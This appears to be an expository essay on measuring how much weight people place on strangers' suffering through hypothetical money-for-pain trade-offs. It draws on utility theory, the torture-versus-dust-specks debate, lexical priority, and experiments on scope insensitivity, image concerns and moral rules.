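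The evidence on ranges is less consistent than the evidence on proportions. Beattie and Baron found that people's trade-offs mostly didn't depend on the range of values in a set of options, while Mellers and Cooke found that they did. Baron's preferred remedy is to show people where their answers conflict and ask them to resolve the conflict. In a study of judgments about health, he and his colleagues found that people had no serious objection to this, and that the results of different methods agreed better afterwards. A researcher could ask the man who refuses €4 for one hour but accepts €100 for a million hours which answer he wants to change.

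### Vera's second and third answers

The tester first offers Vera €10 without pain or €10.01 with an hour of a stranger's pain. She takes the €10.01. The gain is €0.01 and s is 1, so w ≤ 0.01. This agrees with what she said after the equal-cost comparisons, which was that she would let a stranger suffer for a cent.

The tester then offers her €100 if strangers suffer a million hours of severe pain, and nothing if they don't. She refuses. Now g/s is €100 divided by 1,000,000, so w ≥ 0.0001. If h(s) = s, her two answers together give

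0.0001 ≤ w ≤ 0.01

Vera's price for an hour of a stranger's pain, w, is between €0.0001 and €0.01. The tester could narrow this range by offering her €1 for 1,000 hours, or €0.001 per hour. If she refuses, w is between €0.001 and €0.01. If she accepts, it is between €0.0001 and €0.001. Either way, the upper limit would be ten times the lower one, down from a hundred times.

Vera's refusal also helps establish whether she gives suffering a positive weight or uses it only to break ties, which the equal-cost comparisons left open. Someone with a weight of zero would take the €100, and so would Lena, who considers suffering only when the money is equal. If the suffering is what moved Vera, neither description fits her. She also doesn't put suffering first and use money only to break ties, because then she would have refused the cent. Her choices fit a positive weight, since she gives up money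 for strangers, but only when enough of them suffer.

This conclusion doesn't depend on h(s) = s. If h takes another form, the refusal still shows that w·h(1,000,000) is at least €100, so w must be above zero. Only the figure of a hundredth of a cent depends on the harm being proportional to the hours.

But the tester changed both the gain and the number of hours between the two offers, so it isn't yet clear that the hours made the difference. To check, the tester can keep the gain at €100 and reduce the pain to a single hour. Vera let a stranger suffer for an hour in return for one cent, so she should certainly accept €100 for the same hour. If she refuses, the amount of suffering can't explain why she turned down the earlier €100 offer.

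## When a single weight stops fitting the answers

The tester now offers Vera €100,000 if strangers suffer a million hours of severe pain, and nothing if they don't. The gain is a thousand times larger than in her last offer and the pain is the same, but she refuses again. If h(s) = s, turning down €0.10 per hour means that w ≥ 0.1. But she also let a stranger suffer for an hour in return for one cent, which means that w ≤ 0.01, so no single weight fits both choices.

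The fourth answer therefore tests the shape of the formula as well as the size of w. So far the tester has assumed that harm grows in proportion to the hours, that every euro is worth the same to Vera, and that enough money can make up for any amount of pain. Dropping any one of these assumptions could reconcile her answers.

### Harm that grows faster than the hours

The simplest repair is h(s) = s^a, with a above 1. One hour still counts as 1, so accepting the cent still shows that w ≤ 0.01. Refusing the €100,000 shows that

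w·(1,000,000)^a ≥ 100,000

If w has its largest possible value, 0.01, then (1,000,000)^a must be at least 10,000,000. A million is 10^6 and ten million is 10^7, so 6a ≥ 7, and a is at least 7/6. With a smaller w, the curve must be steeper. For example, if w is 0.001, a must be at least 4/3.

An exponent of 7/6 makes little difference at small amounts, since doubling the hours multiplies the harm by about 2.2 instead of 2. With w at 0.01, Vera's price for 1,000 hours would be about €32, compared with €10 if harm were proportional to hours. For a million hours, it would be €100,000 instead of €10,000.

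It is harder to justify counting the hours this way. If one person suffered them in a row, the later hours might be worse because the earlier ones had worn the person down. But if a million people suffer an hour each, nobody's hour hurts more because other people are suffering too. Vera might still mind a catastrophe more than the same amount of pain in scattered accidents, and a utility function can describe that preference whether or not it is reasonable.

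The repair also fails if s includes all the pain in the world. Suppose strangers will suffer ten billion hours of severe pain this year whatever Vera does. A million more hours would raise that total by only 0.01%, and the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. So the million hours would add almost exactly a million times as much harm as a single hour, and the contradiction would return.

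So h has to apply only to the hours that depend on her choice. Her answers then depend on how the tester divides those hours into offers. If the tester makes a million separate offers of one cent for one hour, and she treats each like the first, she ends up with €10,000 and strangers suffer the million hours she wouldn't allow for €100,000.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) discusses separability, a principle that rules out both problems. Under separability, when we rank two outcomes, we can ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect. Mogensen repeats Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Vera would have to give up separability to keep her curve.

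### Money that loses value, and Rabin's theorem

The mismatch could also come from how Vera values money. An extra euro matters less to someone who has just gained €99,999 than to someone who hasn't, so €100,000 may be worth less than ten million times as much to her as one cent. Her answers would be consistent with h(s) = s only if the average euro in the €100,000 were worth at most a tenth of what a euro is worth to her now. If her utility were the logarithm of everything she owned, a common assumption in economics, she would have to own less than about €2,800 for this to be true.

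The tester might look for a better curve by studying her choices about small sums. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that shows how badly this can go wrong. Consider a woman who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, and who would turn it down however rich she was. Expected utility theory explains her refusal by saying that dollars lose value as she gets richer:

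1. She refuses the bet, so the 11 dollars she might gain are together worth no more to her than the 10 she might lose. On average, each dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 of each dollar lost.
2. The last dollar she might gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the first dollar below the range of the bet, which is $21 further down.
3. She would refuse at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar keeps shrinking to 10/11 or less with every further $21.
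4. All the dollars she could ever gain are then worth at most 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) dollars at their present value. The series adds up to 11, so the total is $231.

Losing $231 would lower her utility by at least as much as gaining a trillion dollars would raise it, so she would refuse an even chance of one or the other. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to $100. Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would turn down the large one, so a utility curve that fits the first choice gives an absurd prediction for the second.

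A tester who fits h to a few small amounts of pain runs the same risk. Suppose Vera's answers about one to ten hours suggest that each hour counts 1% less than the one before. Ten hours then count as about 9.6, which is hard to tell from 10. But if the pattern continues forever, all the hours together count as no more than 100. With a w of 0.01, no amount of suffering would then stop her taking €1.01. If each hour instead counts 1% more than the one before, ten hours count as about 10.5, but the thousandth hour alone counts more than 20,000 times as much as the first.

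Economists disagree about what Rabin's theorem refutes. Rabin aimed it at expected utility theory, and suspected that people turn down small bets because they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop expected utility.

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) describes a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who hold that the absurd results arise when utility depends on total wealth but not when it depends on income. If the woman's curve starts over with each bet, her refusals at different levels of wealth all involve the same short part of it, and step 3 no longer follows. Vera's curve for harm had to start over in the same way. Whether or not Cox and Sadiraj are right, the tester can learn how Vera values a million hours only by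 asking her about that many.

### Concern with a ceiling

Extreme offers can also make a concerned person look indifferent. Ida has a w of 0.005, and her harm function levels off:

h(s) = s/(1 + s/1000)

One hour counts as 0.999, a thousand hours as 500 and a million as 999, and no amount reaches 1,000. The penalty w·h(s) therefore never reaches €5, so Ida takes €6 for any amount of suffering. If a tester never offered less than €6, she would accept every offer, just as an indifferent person would. But she refuses a tenth of a cent for one hour, because the penalty for that hour is almost half a cent.

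If the tester assumed h(s) = s, accepting €6 for a million hours would imply w is at most €0.000006 per hour, but refusing the tenth of a cent would imply it is at least €0.001. Ida's answers conflict because her price rises too slowly for a proportional h, unlike Vera's, which rose too fast.

To detect Ida's concern, a tester has to lower the gain as well as increase the harm. Going from a million hours of pain to a billion raises her penalty by only half a cent, but she refuses €4 once it comes with more than 4,000 hours.

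In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) objects to valuations like Ida's. He considers a series of slight pains whose badness is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so that infinitely many add up to only 2. He asks why one person's slight irritation should matter less because people in distant galaxies are irritated too. This is a good reason to doubt that a person's suffering is less bad when others suffer too, but it doesn't show that nobody values suffering as Ida does.

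A ceiling on the penalty can also be too low for choices to reveal. If Ida's penalty never reached half a cent, she would take every gain she could notice and choose exactly like Lena, who considers suffering only when the money is equal.

No finite number of acceptances can prove that a weight is zero, because any positive weight below the smallest ratio of gain to harm among the accepted offers fits all the answers.

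Some people might also ignore small harms and care about large ones. Suppose a man gives no weight to anything under 100 hours of pain and values larger amounts at €0.001 per hour. He is truly indifferent between no pain and one hour. This tie doesn't show that w is zero, as it would if h rose from the start, because his h is flat below 100 hours.

Parfit described the danger of ignoring small harms in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but each can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. The man who ignores such harms could take part with a clear conscience if he judged each press of the button separately.

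### Seven people and four tests

The next table compares seven people. In the first two tests they get €10 either way and choose between no pain and some pain. In the other two they can take or refuse a sum of money that comes with a million hours of pain. The person who gives suffering absolute priority always prefers less of it, and considers money only when the suffering is equal.

| Person | Tie, one hour | Tie, a million hours | €0.01 for a million hours | €100,000 for a million hours |
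|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | Either | Either | Takes it | Takes it |
| Small proportional weight (€0.001 per hour) | Painless | Painless | Refuses | Takes it |
| Levelling off (Ida) | Painless | Painless | Refuses | Takes it |
| Ignores harms under 100 hours | Either | Painless | Refuses | Takes it |
| Tie-breaker only (Lena) | Painless | Painless | Takes it | Takes it |
| Absolute priority | Painless | Painless | Refuses | Refuses |
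| Negative weight (Otto) | Painful | Painful | Takes it | Takes it |

These tests don't separate Ida from the person with a small proportional weight. An offer of €6 for a million hours of pain would, because Ida would accept it and the other person would refuse. Ida counts that much pain as equivalent to losing less than €5, while the other person counts it as equivalent to losing €1,000. The offer of €100,000 is the least informative of the four about indifference, because everyone except the person with absolute priority accepts it.

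Vera refused it, but she doesn't fit the row for absolute priority either, because she once accepted a cent in exchange for an hour of a stranger's pain. She may have a steep harm function, or she may accept money for small amounts of suffering but refuse any sum for large ones.

### Suffering that no sum can offset

To tell whether Vera has a very high price or would refuse any amount, the tester can keep the offer at €100,000 and make the pain uncertain. This is easier than offering more and more money, because extra money eventually means little to her and she may stop believing the offers. Suppose she would need a billion euros to allow a million hours of pain for certain. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility and values money in proportion to its amount, she should take the €100,000 once the chance of the pain falls below one in 10,000, whereas someone who gives absolute priority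 to preventing the pain would refuse even at one in a trillion.

That refusal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, the condition about changing the odds that Lena also violates. The axiom requires this person to prefer some lottery between €100,000 without pain and €100,000 with a million hours of pain to getting nothing. They reject every such lottery, so no utility function can represent their preferences by its average, however large a number it assigns to pain. They can still rank every pair of options without going in circles, by comparing expected suffering first and money only if the suffering is equal.

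Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, argues against rankings of this kind. If one concern always came before another, he says, the lower one would never affect a decision, because some tiny difference in the higher one would already have settled it. He borrows an example from Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harming humans or letting them come to harm. If that law had strict priority, no robot would ever show any sign of obeying the other two laws.

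Driving to a cheaper shop slightly increases the risk that a stranger is injured, so someone who gave absolute priority to preventing suffering could never make the trip just to save money. Lena's concern for strangers, by contrast, would hardly ever influence what she did outside an experiment, because it matters only when two options bring exactly the same amount of money, and real options almost never do.

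Yudkowsky concludes that any value worth thinking about must be worth trading off against the others. His argument is strong against people who claim to give one value absolute priority but live normally, such as those he mentions who insist that no sum is worth a loss of health and then choose the cheapest health insurance. The argument doesn't show that absolute priority is contradictory. A person could soften that priority by ignoring tiny probabilities, though expected utility theory still wouldn't describe their choices.

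### Torture against dust specks

In 2007, Yudkowsky had already posed the best-known question about extreme trade-offs, which asks whether you would prefer that one person be tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye that irritates them for a moment. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse.

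*How bad is the torture option?* defends the same answer with an estimate. It supposes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. It counts about 1.5 billion perceptions in fifty years, but that is the number of seconds. There should be almost 16 billion perceptions, which makes the torture as bad as about eight quadrillion specks. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because 3^^^3 is far larger than any such estimate. But the calculation assumes that a moment of torture equals some finite number of specks, which people who choose the specks deny.

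Bentham's Bulldog defends that assumption with a spectrum argument. It starts with one person in painfully hot water at 200 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees seems worse still. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are in water at 110 degrees, which is merely uncomfortable. If each step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive, the last situation is worse than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up transitivity or hold that at some step a drop of a hundredth of a degree matters more than any increase in the number of victims.

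The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that a boundary can be reached gradually and still matter absolutely. A slightly bad state differs very little from a neutral one, yet no number of neutral states is as bad as one slightly bad state. A similar boundary might separate mild from unbearable suffering. The example shows that a tiny step can matter absolutely, but the comparison is imperfect because neutral states contain nothing bad to add up, whereas each person in the slightly cooler water is still in agony.

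One reader answered Bentham's Bulldog by arguing that a trillion small discomforts never add up to agony, just as a trillion raindrops at 20 degrees never add up to the temperature of a bolt of plasma at 10,000 degrees. Heat does add up, though, and a trillion raindrops hold far more of it than a small bolt of plasma. Nobody claims that the specks put anyone in agony. The two sides disagree about whether badness across many people behaves like temperature or like heat, and the analogy doesn't settle that.

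Bentham's Bulldog also adapts an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose you can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take a one-in-N chance of sparing one person torture, where N is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now suppose the same choice arises in N separate galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, and what happens in one has no bearing on another, then it is better to prevent them in all of the galaxies.

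But together, the N small chances would have spared one person torture on average. The probability of sparing at least one person would have been about 63%, and with ten times as many galaxies it would have been almost 100%. So if each choice was right, enough stubbed toes are worse than one torture. A believer in absolute priority has to reject the first step and let everyone's toes be stubbed for a practically zero chance of sparing someone torture.

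### An argument for absolute priority

Mogensen derives absolute priority from premises that many people accept. He considers lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, the view that some lives contain suffering so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it. This is a claim about which populations are morally better, not about how much anyone wants money.

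His argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives barely not worth living. The second is that enough lives barely not worth living outweigh any number of good lives. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that separability holds.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than k slightly bad ones. By separability we could repeat the swap, so two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k slightly bad ones, and so on. This eventually contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. For any number of good lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

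Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, because the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. He allows that the threshold for such a life could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live one, and that a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what we should do.

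Mogensen also doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports the view. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks they do so because they believe it is wrong to use the child in this way. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives far away and that the city doesn't benefit from her misery but would have to give up its happiness to rescue her.

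Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable does little to avoid the conclusion, because a similar one still follows for some larger number of tortured lives. Someone could reject the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer about the specks. Or they could reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones.

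Mogensen describes a theory of the second kind that gives each life one score for deep matters, such as autonomy, and another for trivial ones. Its simplest version ranks populations by their total on the first score and uses the second only to break ties. Rejecting the second premise therefore still leaves a lexical ranking, but one that gives priority to great goods instead of great suffering. If all populations are comparable, we can avoid such rankings only by accepting that enough slight harms outweigh any number of terrible ones.

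### Whether to trust intuitions about vast numbers

People who choose the dust specks mostly rely on a strong feeling that no number of specks could be as bad as torture. Evidence suggests that such feelings grow much more slowly than the numbers involved. *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the amount is proportional to a power of the number of birds, the first and last answers give an exponent of about 0.02, whereas Vera's answers need an exponent of at least 7/6. In another study, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one.

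Yudkowsky describes an Israeli experiment in which people could contribute to medical treatment for a group of eight sick children or for one child from the group. The treatment cost the same in both cases, but people gave far more to the single child. He thinks they did so because people fail to multiply, not because of a moral truth about how eight children's welfare compares with one child's. He and Bentham's Bulldog distrust our feelings about dust specks for the same reason.

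It remains uncertain how general this failure is. Exxon paid for the bird study while facing lawsuits over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Two economists, Diamond and Hausman, asserted in 1994 that few tests had compared separate groups, apart from those by Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30 such tests, so a few famous failures can't represent the whole literature. For *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2020), Lopes and Kipperberg asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their main analysis did not clearly show whether people attended to the size.

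If people do neglect numbers, their feeling that the torture is worse than the specks is weaker evidence, though this doesn't prove that the specks are worse. Our feelings about the later steps of the spectrum argument are also suspect, because those steps compare groups far larger than anyone can picture. But the steps rely on the principle that a slightly milder agony for a hundred times as many people is worse, which seems right for one victim and a hundred, where the numbers are easy to grasp. People who reject the principle have to explain why it would fail for larger groups.

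Neglecting the number of hours can't explain Vera's answers, because she let one hour of pain happen for a cent and refused to let a million happen for €100,000. She may instead have neglected the money. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that the sums people name in surveys on public issues are better understood as expressing attitudes than economic preferences. A million hours of pain may have horrified Vera so much that she would have refused any sum. The lower limit of €0.10 per hour would then reflect her horror rather than the price she puts on an hour of pain.

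The tester can check this by asking Vera for the smallest sum she would accept for one hour, ten hours, a hundred and so on, in steps she can picture. If harm is proportional to hours, her price should rise tenfold each time. With an exponent of 7/6 it should rise about fifteenfold, and with a ceiling like Ida's it should stop rising. If she names a price for 1,000 hours but refuses any sum for 10,000, the tester can ask about 2,000 and 5,000, and keep narrowing the gap. At some point she would have to accept a sum for one number of hours but refuse any sum for one hour more. When Vera sees this, she may decide to name a price for the million hours after all.

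## Why a refusal may not show concern about suffering

Every lower limit on Vera's weight so far assumes that she refused because of the strangers' suffering. Her refusal is weaker evidence of this if accepting would also bring her a separate loss, c. In Gilead's version of the mandarin case, for example, the harm would come back to the killer. For Vera, c could come from fear of discovery, expected guilt, damage to her self-image or a rule against hurting people.

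Vera let a stranger suffer for an hour in return for one cent, so c was at most one cent in that case. If c explains her later refusals, it must grow with the amount of pain. Fear and guilt do grow this way, because a million hours of pain is far worse to have on one's record or conscience than one hour. The tester therefore can't separate c from concern just by adding hours, and has to change something that affects only one of them.

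### Fear, guilt and doubts about the offer

Fear of discovery is the easiest motive to remove. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, used a double-blind procedure for some participants. A randomly chosen participant who took no part in the main task handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so the experimenters could not connect a choice with a person. If Vera refuses an offer openly but accepts it under this procedure, she was afraid of what others would do or think.

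Secrecy doesn't remove guilt, because Vera will still know what she did. She might give up €100,000 to avoid a lifetime of remorse. Her remorse would suggest that she isn't entirely indifferent, but it could also be a leftover from her upbringing that she would gladly be rid of. A hypothetical pill could separate concern for the strangers from the wish to avoid guilt. It would make her forget the offer as soon as she had answered and believe that she had inherited the money. Guilt would then give her no reason to refuse, but the strangers would suffer as much as before.

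She may also not believe the offer. Let p be the probability, in her opinion, that she would get the money if she accepted, and q the probability that the strangers would suffer. If nothing else moves her, a refusal shows that

w·h(s) ≥ (p/q)·g

Suppose she is sure about the pain but thinks she has only a one in a thousand chance of being paid. Turning down €100,000 then shows no more concern than turning down a certain €100. If she doubts the pain more than the money, she may accept because she thinks nobody will get hurt, and the tester may wrongly conclude that she is indifferent to suffering. The tester can reduce these doubts by using sums small enough to pay on the spot, and can ask her afterwards what she believed.

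### Imagined and real shocks

If Vera knows that nobody will pay her the €100,000, she loses nothing by refusing it. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) measured how much it matters whether the money is real. They gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person. Spending the full pound cancelled the shock, and spending nothing delivered the strongest one. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant could take home as much as £200.

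The experimenters worked hard to convince participants that the shocks were real. Each participant met the other person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and felt a mild sample shock. During the task, participants watched the person's hand react to real shocks in a video that they thought was live but was prerecorded.

Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the 20 people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. All 20 kept some of the money, but only 7% of those who imagined the choice said they would. In a separate group of 88 people who had predicted the results, 74% expected the real choice to make people kinder.

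Disbelief doesn't seem to explain the difference. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the shocks, and the 15 who believed in them most firmly still kept £11.75. How much participants felt watched had no clear connection with how much they kept either, but only 15 people answered that question, too few to rule out a connection.

However, the two groups answered different questions. People given the written version had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it, whereas people in the real task could spend any part of each pound. The average and spread of the imagined answers are almost exactly what we would get if two of the 26 people had kept everything and the other 24 had kept nothing. Someone who would really have spent half the money had to answer all or nothing, and most people in that position presumably gave the more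 decent answer, that they would spend it all.

A second study supports this suspicion. FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imagined version more realistic in steps, first with a fuller description, then with all 20 rounds on a computer, and finally with the meeting and the sample shock. People kept more money at each step. In the last version, they kept about as much as in the real task, although the money and the shocks were still imaginary. A hypothetical question can therefore predict real behaviour if people go through the choice in enough detail. A single question about €100,000 and a million hours of pain gives Vera almost no detail.

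The real choices don't measure only the weight people give to pain either. *Moral Chivalry* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2016) repeated the task with 57 people and changed who received the shocks. Participants kept £12.54 if the victim was a man and £8.76 if the victim was a woman, although the videos were matched for the amount of pain shown. Participants may have given a woman's pain more weight, but they may also have given up some of the money to avoid breaking a social norm against hurting women. The tester should keep the victims the same whenever she compares two of Vera's answers.

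### Looking good to others and to oneself

Vera may refuse because she wants to look like a caring person. We can add this motive to her utility function:

U = m − w·h(s) + μ·r

Here r is how caring her choice makes her seem, and μ is how much that matters to her. The audience can be other people, or Vera herself if she judges her character by remembering what she did. A double-blind procedure hides her choice from other people but not from herself.

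Bénabou and colleagues used a model of this kind to show that the way a tester asks can change how moral people seem. They compared two common methods. In direct elicitation, a person accepts or refuses a single offer. With a price list, the person responds to many offers at once, and a random draw decides which one counts.

Suppose preventing some harm is really worth €40 to Bob. If he refuses a single offer of €200 to look good, he loses €160. Now suppose he instead gets a list of prices from €0 to €200, one of which will be drawn at random, with each equally likely. If he refuses them all, the price drawn will often be one he would have refused anyway or one that costs him little to refuse. His expected loss is only €64, and he still looks like someone who can't be bought. Bob will therefore exaggerate more on a price list than with a single offer if his image matters a great deal to him.

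If Bob's image matters only a little to him, the list has the opposite effect. He may refuse a single offer of €45, since refusing loses him only €5 and makes him look as good as people who care much more. On the list, those people show that they care more by refusing much higher prices, and matching them would cost Bob too much.

To test this, Bénabou and colleagues let 697 people at the University of Bonn choose between money and a €350 donation that would pay to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save one life on average. Some participants were offered only €100, and others were given a list of prices from €0 to €200. In the double-blind version, participants' only audience was a partner who didn't know who they were. In the public version, they had to read their choices aloud to a three-person committee that would rate them. The table shows the share who chose saving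 a life over €100.

| Method | Double-blind | In front of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Price list | 48.3% | 71.9% |

The order of the two methods reversed, as the model predicts. Neither difference between the methods was significant on its own (p = 0.065 and p = 0.070), but the committee raised the share significantly more with the price list than with the single offer. When another 366 people made a choice unrelated to morality, between money and a voucher for the university's shop, the two methods gave similar results.

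Some people refused every amount on the list. Under the double-blind procedure, 26.4% refused even €200, and in front of the committee 43.8% did. Bénabou and colleagues treat the lower figure as an upper limit on the share of people who would refuse any price on principle, because someone who cares only about outcomes and image may also refuse everything on a short list. Someone who values a life at more than €200 may also refuse every amount.

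Asking Vera for the smallest sum she would accept for one hour of pain, for ten hours, and so on is close to using a price list. Her answers may be much too high if the tester is sitting opposite her. The tester should collect them anonymously and compare some of them with her answers to single offers.

Self-image is harder to control for. In a review, Bénabou and Henkel connect it with the gap between hypothetical and real choices, the use of excuses, and the avoidance of information. That avoidance suggests a control. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which choice was better for another participant. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. The tester could offer Vera €100 and a sealed note that says whether strangers will suffer if she takes it. She will open the note if she cares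 about the strangers, because it could change her choice, but she may take the money without reading it if she only wants to think well of herself.

### Rules against causing harm

Vera may also refuse because she thinks it wrong to hurt people for money, whatever the outcomes are worth. Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If Vera refused only because she gave suffering a very large weight, she would still inflict an hour of pain to stop somebody else from causing a thousand hours of it. A side constraint against hurting people would forbid that.

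The formula U = m − w·h(s) can't express a rule of this kind because it depends only on outcomes. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, extend the utility function to u(x, d), where x is the outcome and d is the decision. For Vera, x consists of her money and the strangers' pain. A simple version is

u(x, d) = m − w·h(s) − k·d

where d is 1 if she agrees to cause the pain and 0 if she refuses, and k is what agreeing costs her in itself. A woman with a w of zero and a k of €200 turns down €100 for a million hours of pain, although she is indifferent to the pain.

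If k is finite, she breaks her rule when the stakes are high enough, whereas under a true side constraint she never breaks it. Chen and Schonger write such a constraint as a lexical ranking, in which the person compares decisions first and considers outcomes only if the decisions are equally acceptable. Their example is Immanuel Kant, who held that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house.

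Their test varies the probability that a decision takes effect. Suppose Vera writes her answer to an offer on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. With probability p, the tester opens the envelope and carries out her decision. Otherwise the tester shreds it unread, and she gets nothing and nobody suffers. If Vera cares only about outcomes, accepting changes her expected utility by

p·(g − w·h(s))

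Lowering p makes this number smaller but never changes its sign, so she should give the same answer whether p is 100% or 1%. Chen and Schonger prove that this holds even for people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they never prefer a lottery with worse chances of getting the outcomes they like.

Someone with an absolute rule also gives the same answer at every p, since writing "yes" breaks the rule even if nobody reads it. Only someone who weighs the two concerns against each other will change their answer. Suppose she is offered €100, minds the pain as much as losing €50, and minds agreeing to it as much as losing another €10. Accepting is then worth 50p − 10 euros to her. She accepts if her decision is certain to count, because she is €40 better off, but refuses if p is below 20%.

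Chen and Schonger ran the experiment in Zurich with donations instead of pain. Participants, most of whom had 20 Swiss francs, decided in writing how much to give to Doctors Without Borders. They had seen the shredder and the wheel that would determine whose envelopes were opened. Each decision had either a 3 in 16 or a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect. The experimenters could analyse only the 71 of 264 envelopes that they opened. On average, people gave 25% of their money if the decision would probably count and 38% if it probably wouldn't.

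In an online version, 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. They gave 18% if their decision was certain to count and 27% if it had a one in a hundred chance of counting. This experiment was much larger, but the researchers could see every decision, so some participants may have wanted to impress them.

People might also give more at low probabilities to make up for the smaller chance that the charity receives anything. To check this, Chen and Schonger varied what would happen if a decision didn't count. For some participants the charity would then get nothing, and for others it would get the whole sum. People who wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average should give more at low probabilities in the first case and less in the second. In Zurich, donations rose in both cases as the probability fell, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34%. Participants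 also didn't decide noticeably faster when their decision was unlikely to count, which suggests they weren't just thinking less carefully.

The results are evidence against the view that people care only about outcomes, although the Zurich result is weak because the sample was small (the main regression was significant only at the 10% level). They are less convincing as evidence of duty, because self-image could produce the same pattern. Shredding hides a decision from everyone except the person who made it. Someone who wants to think of themselves as generous can write down a large donation that will probably never happen, at little expected cost, so they will also give more as p falls. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in theory, but their shredding experiment can't separate the two.

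If Vera accepts an offer at 100% and refuses it at 1%, something besides the outcomes affects her choice. If she refuses at every probability, she may give suffering a positive weight or follow an absolute rule against inflicting pain. The tester can find out which with a case like Nozick's, in which inflicting an hour of pain prevents a thousand hours of it. Vera will inflict the hour if she gives suffering a positive weight, but not if she follows the rule.

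### The egoist's reply

Psychological egoists hold that people ultimately want only their own good. An egoist could accept that Vera refuses because of the suffering and still say that she does so only to spare herself the distress of thinking about it.

Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in his sermons of 1726. We get pleasure from achieving something only if we already wanted it, so the pleasure can't be all we wanted. Similarly, Vera would hardly be distressed by the strangers' pain if she didn't already want them not to suffer. But the argument isn't decisive, because distress doesn't always come from such a desire. Most people hate the sound of fingernails on a blackboard and want it to stop, but they aren't concerned for the blackboard. Other people's screams could affect Vera in the same way.

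Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested the egoist's claim in 1981 by giving some people an easy way to avoid watching someone suffer. In their best-known experiment, 44 students watched what they believed was live television of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine found the shocks very hard to bear because of a childhood accident, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the students knew that if they said no, they would have to watch the remaining shocks, while the others knew they could leave.

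Batson also tried to vary how much empathy the students felt by telling them that Elaine's interests and values were either similar to theirs or very different. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

| Elaine's values and interests | Easy to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the student's | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to the student's | 91% | 82% |

If people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can walk away. Students who thought Elaine was unlike them did help less when they could leave. Those who thought she was like them helped about as often whether or not they could leave, which suggests that they wanted to end Elaine's pain and not just to stop seeing it.

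An egoist can answer that leaving the room doesn't stop anyone from remembering Elaine. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker (2009) therefore led some participants to expect they would soon forget the person in need, and people who felt strong empathy still helped. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had objected in 1997 that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so helping isn't entirely selfless. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that experiments like Batson's can't rule out every form of egoism, because an egoist can always suggest another private reward.

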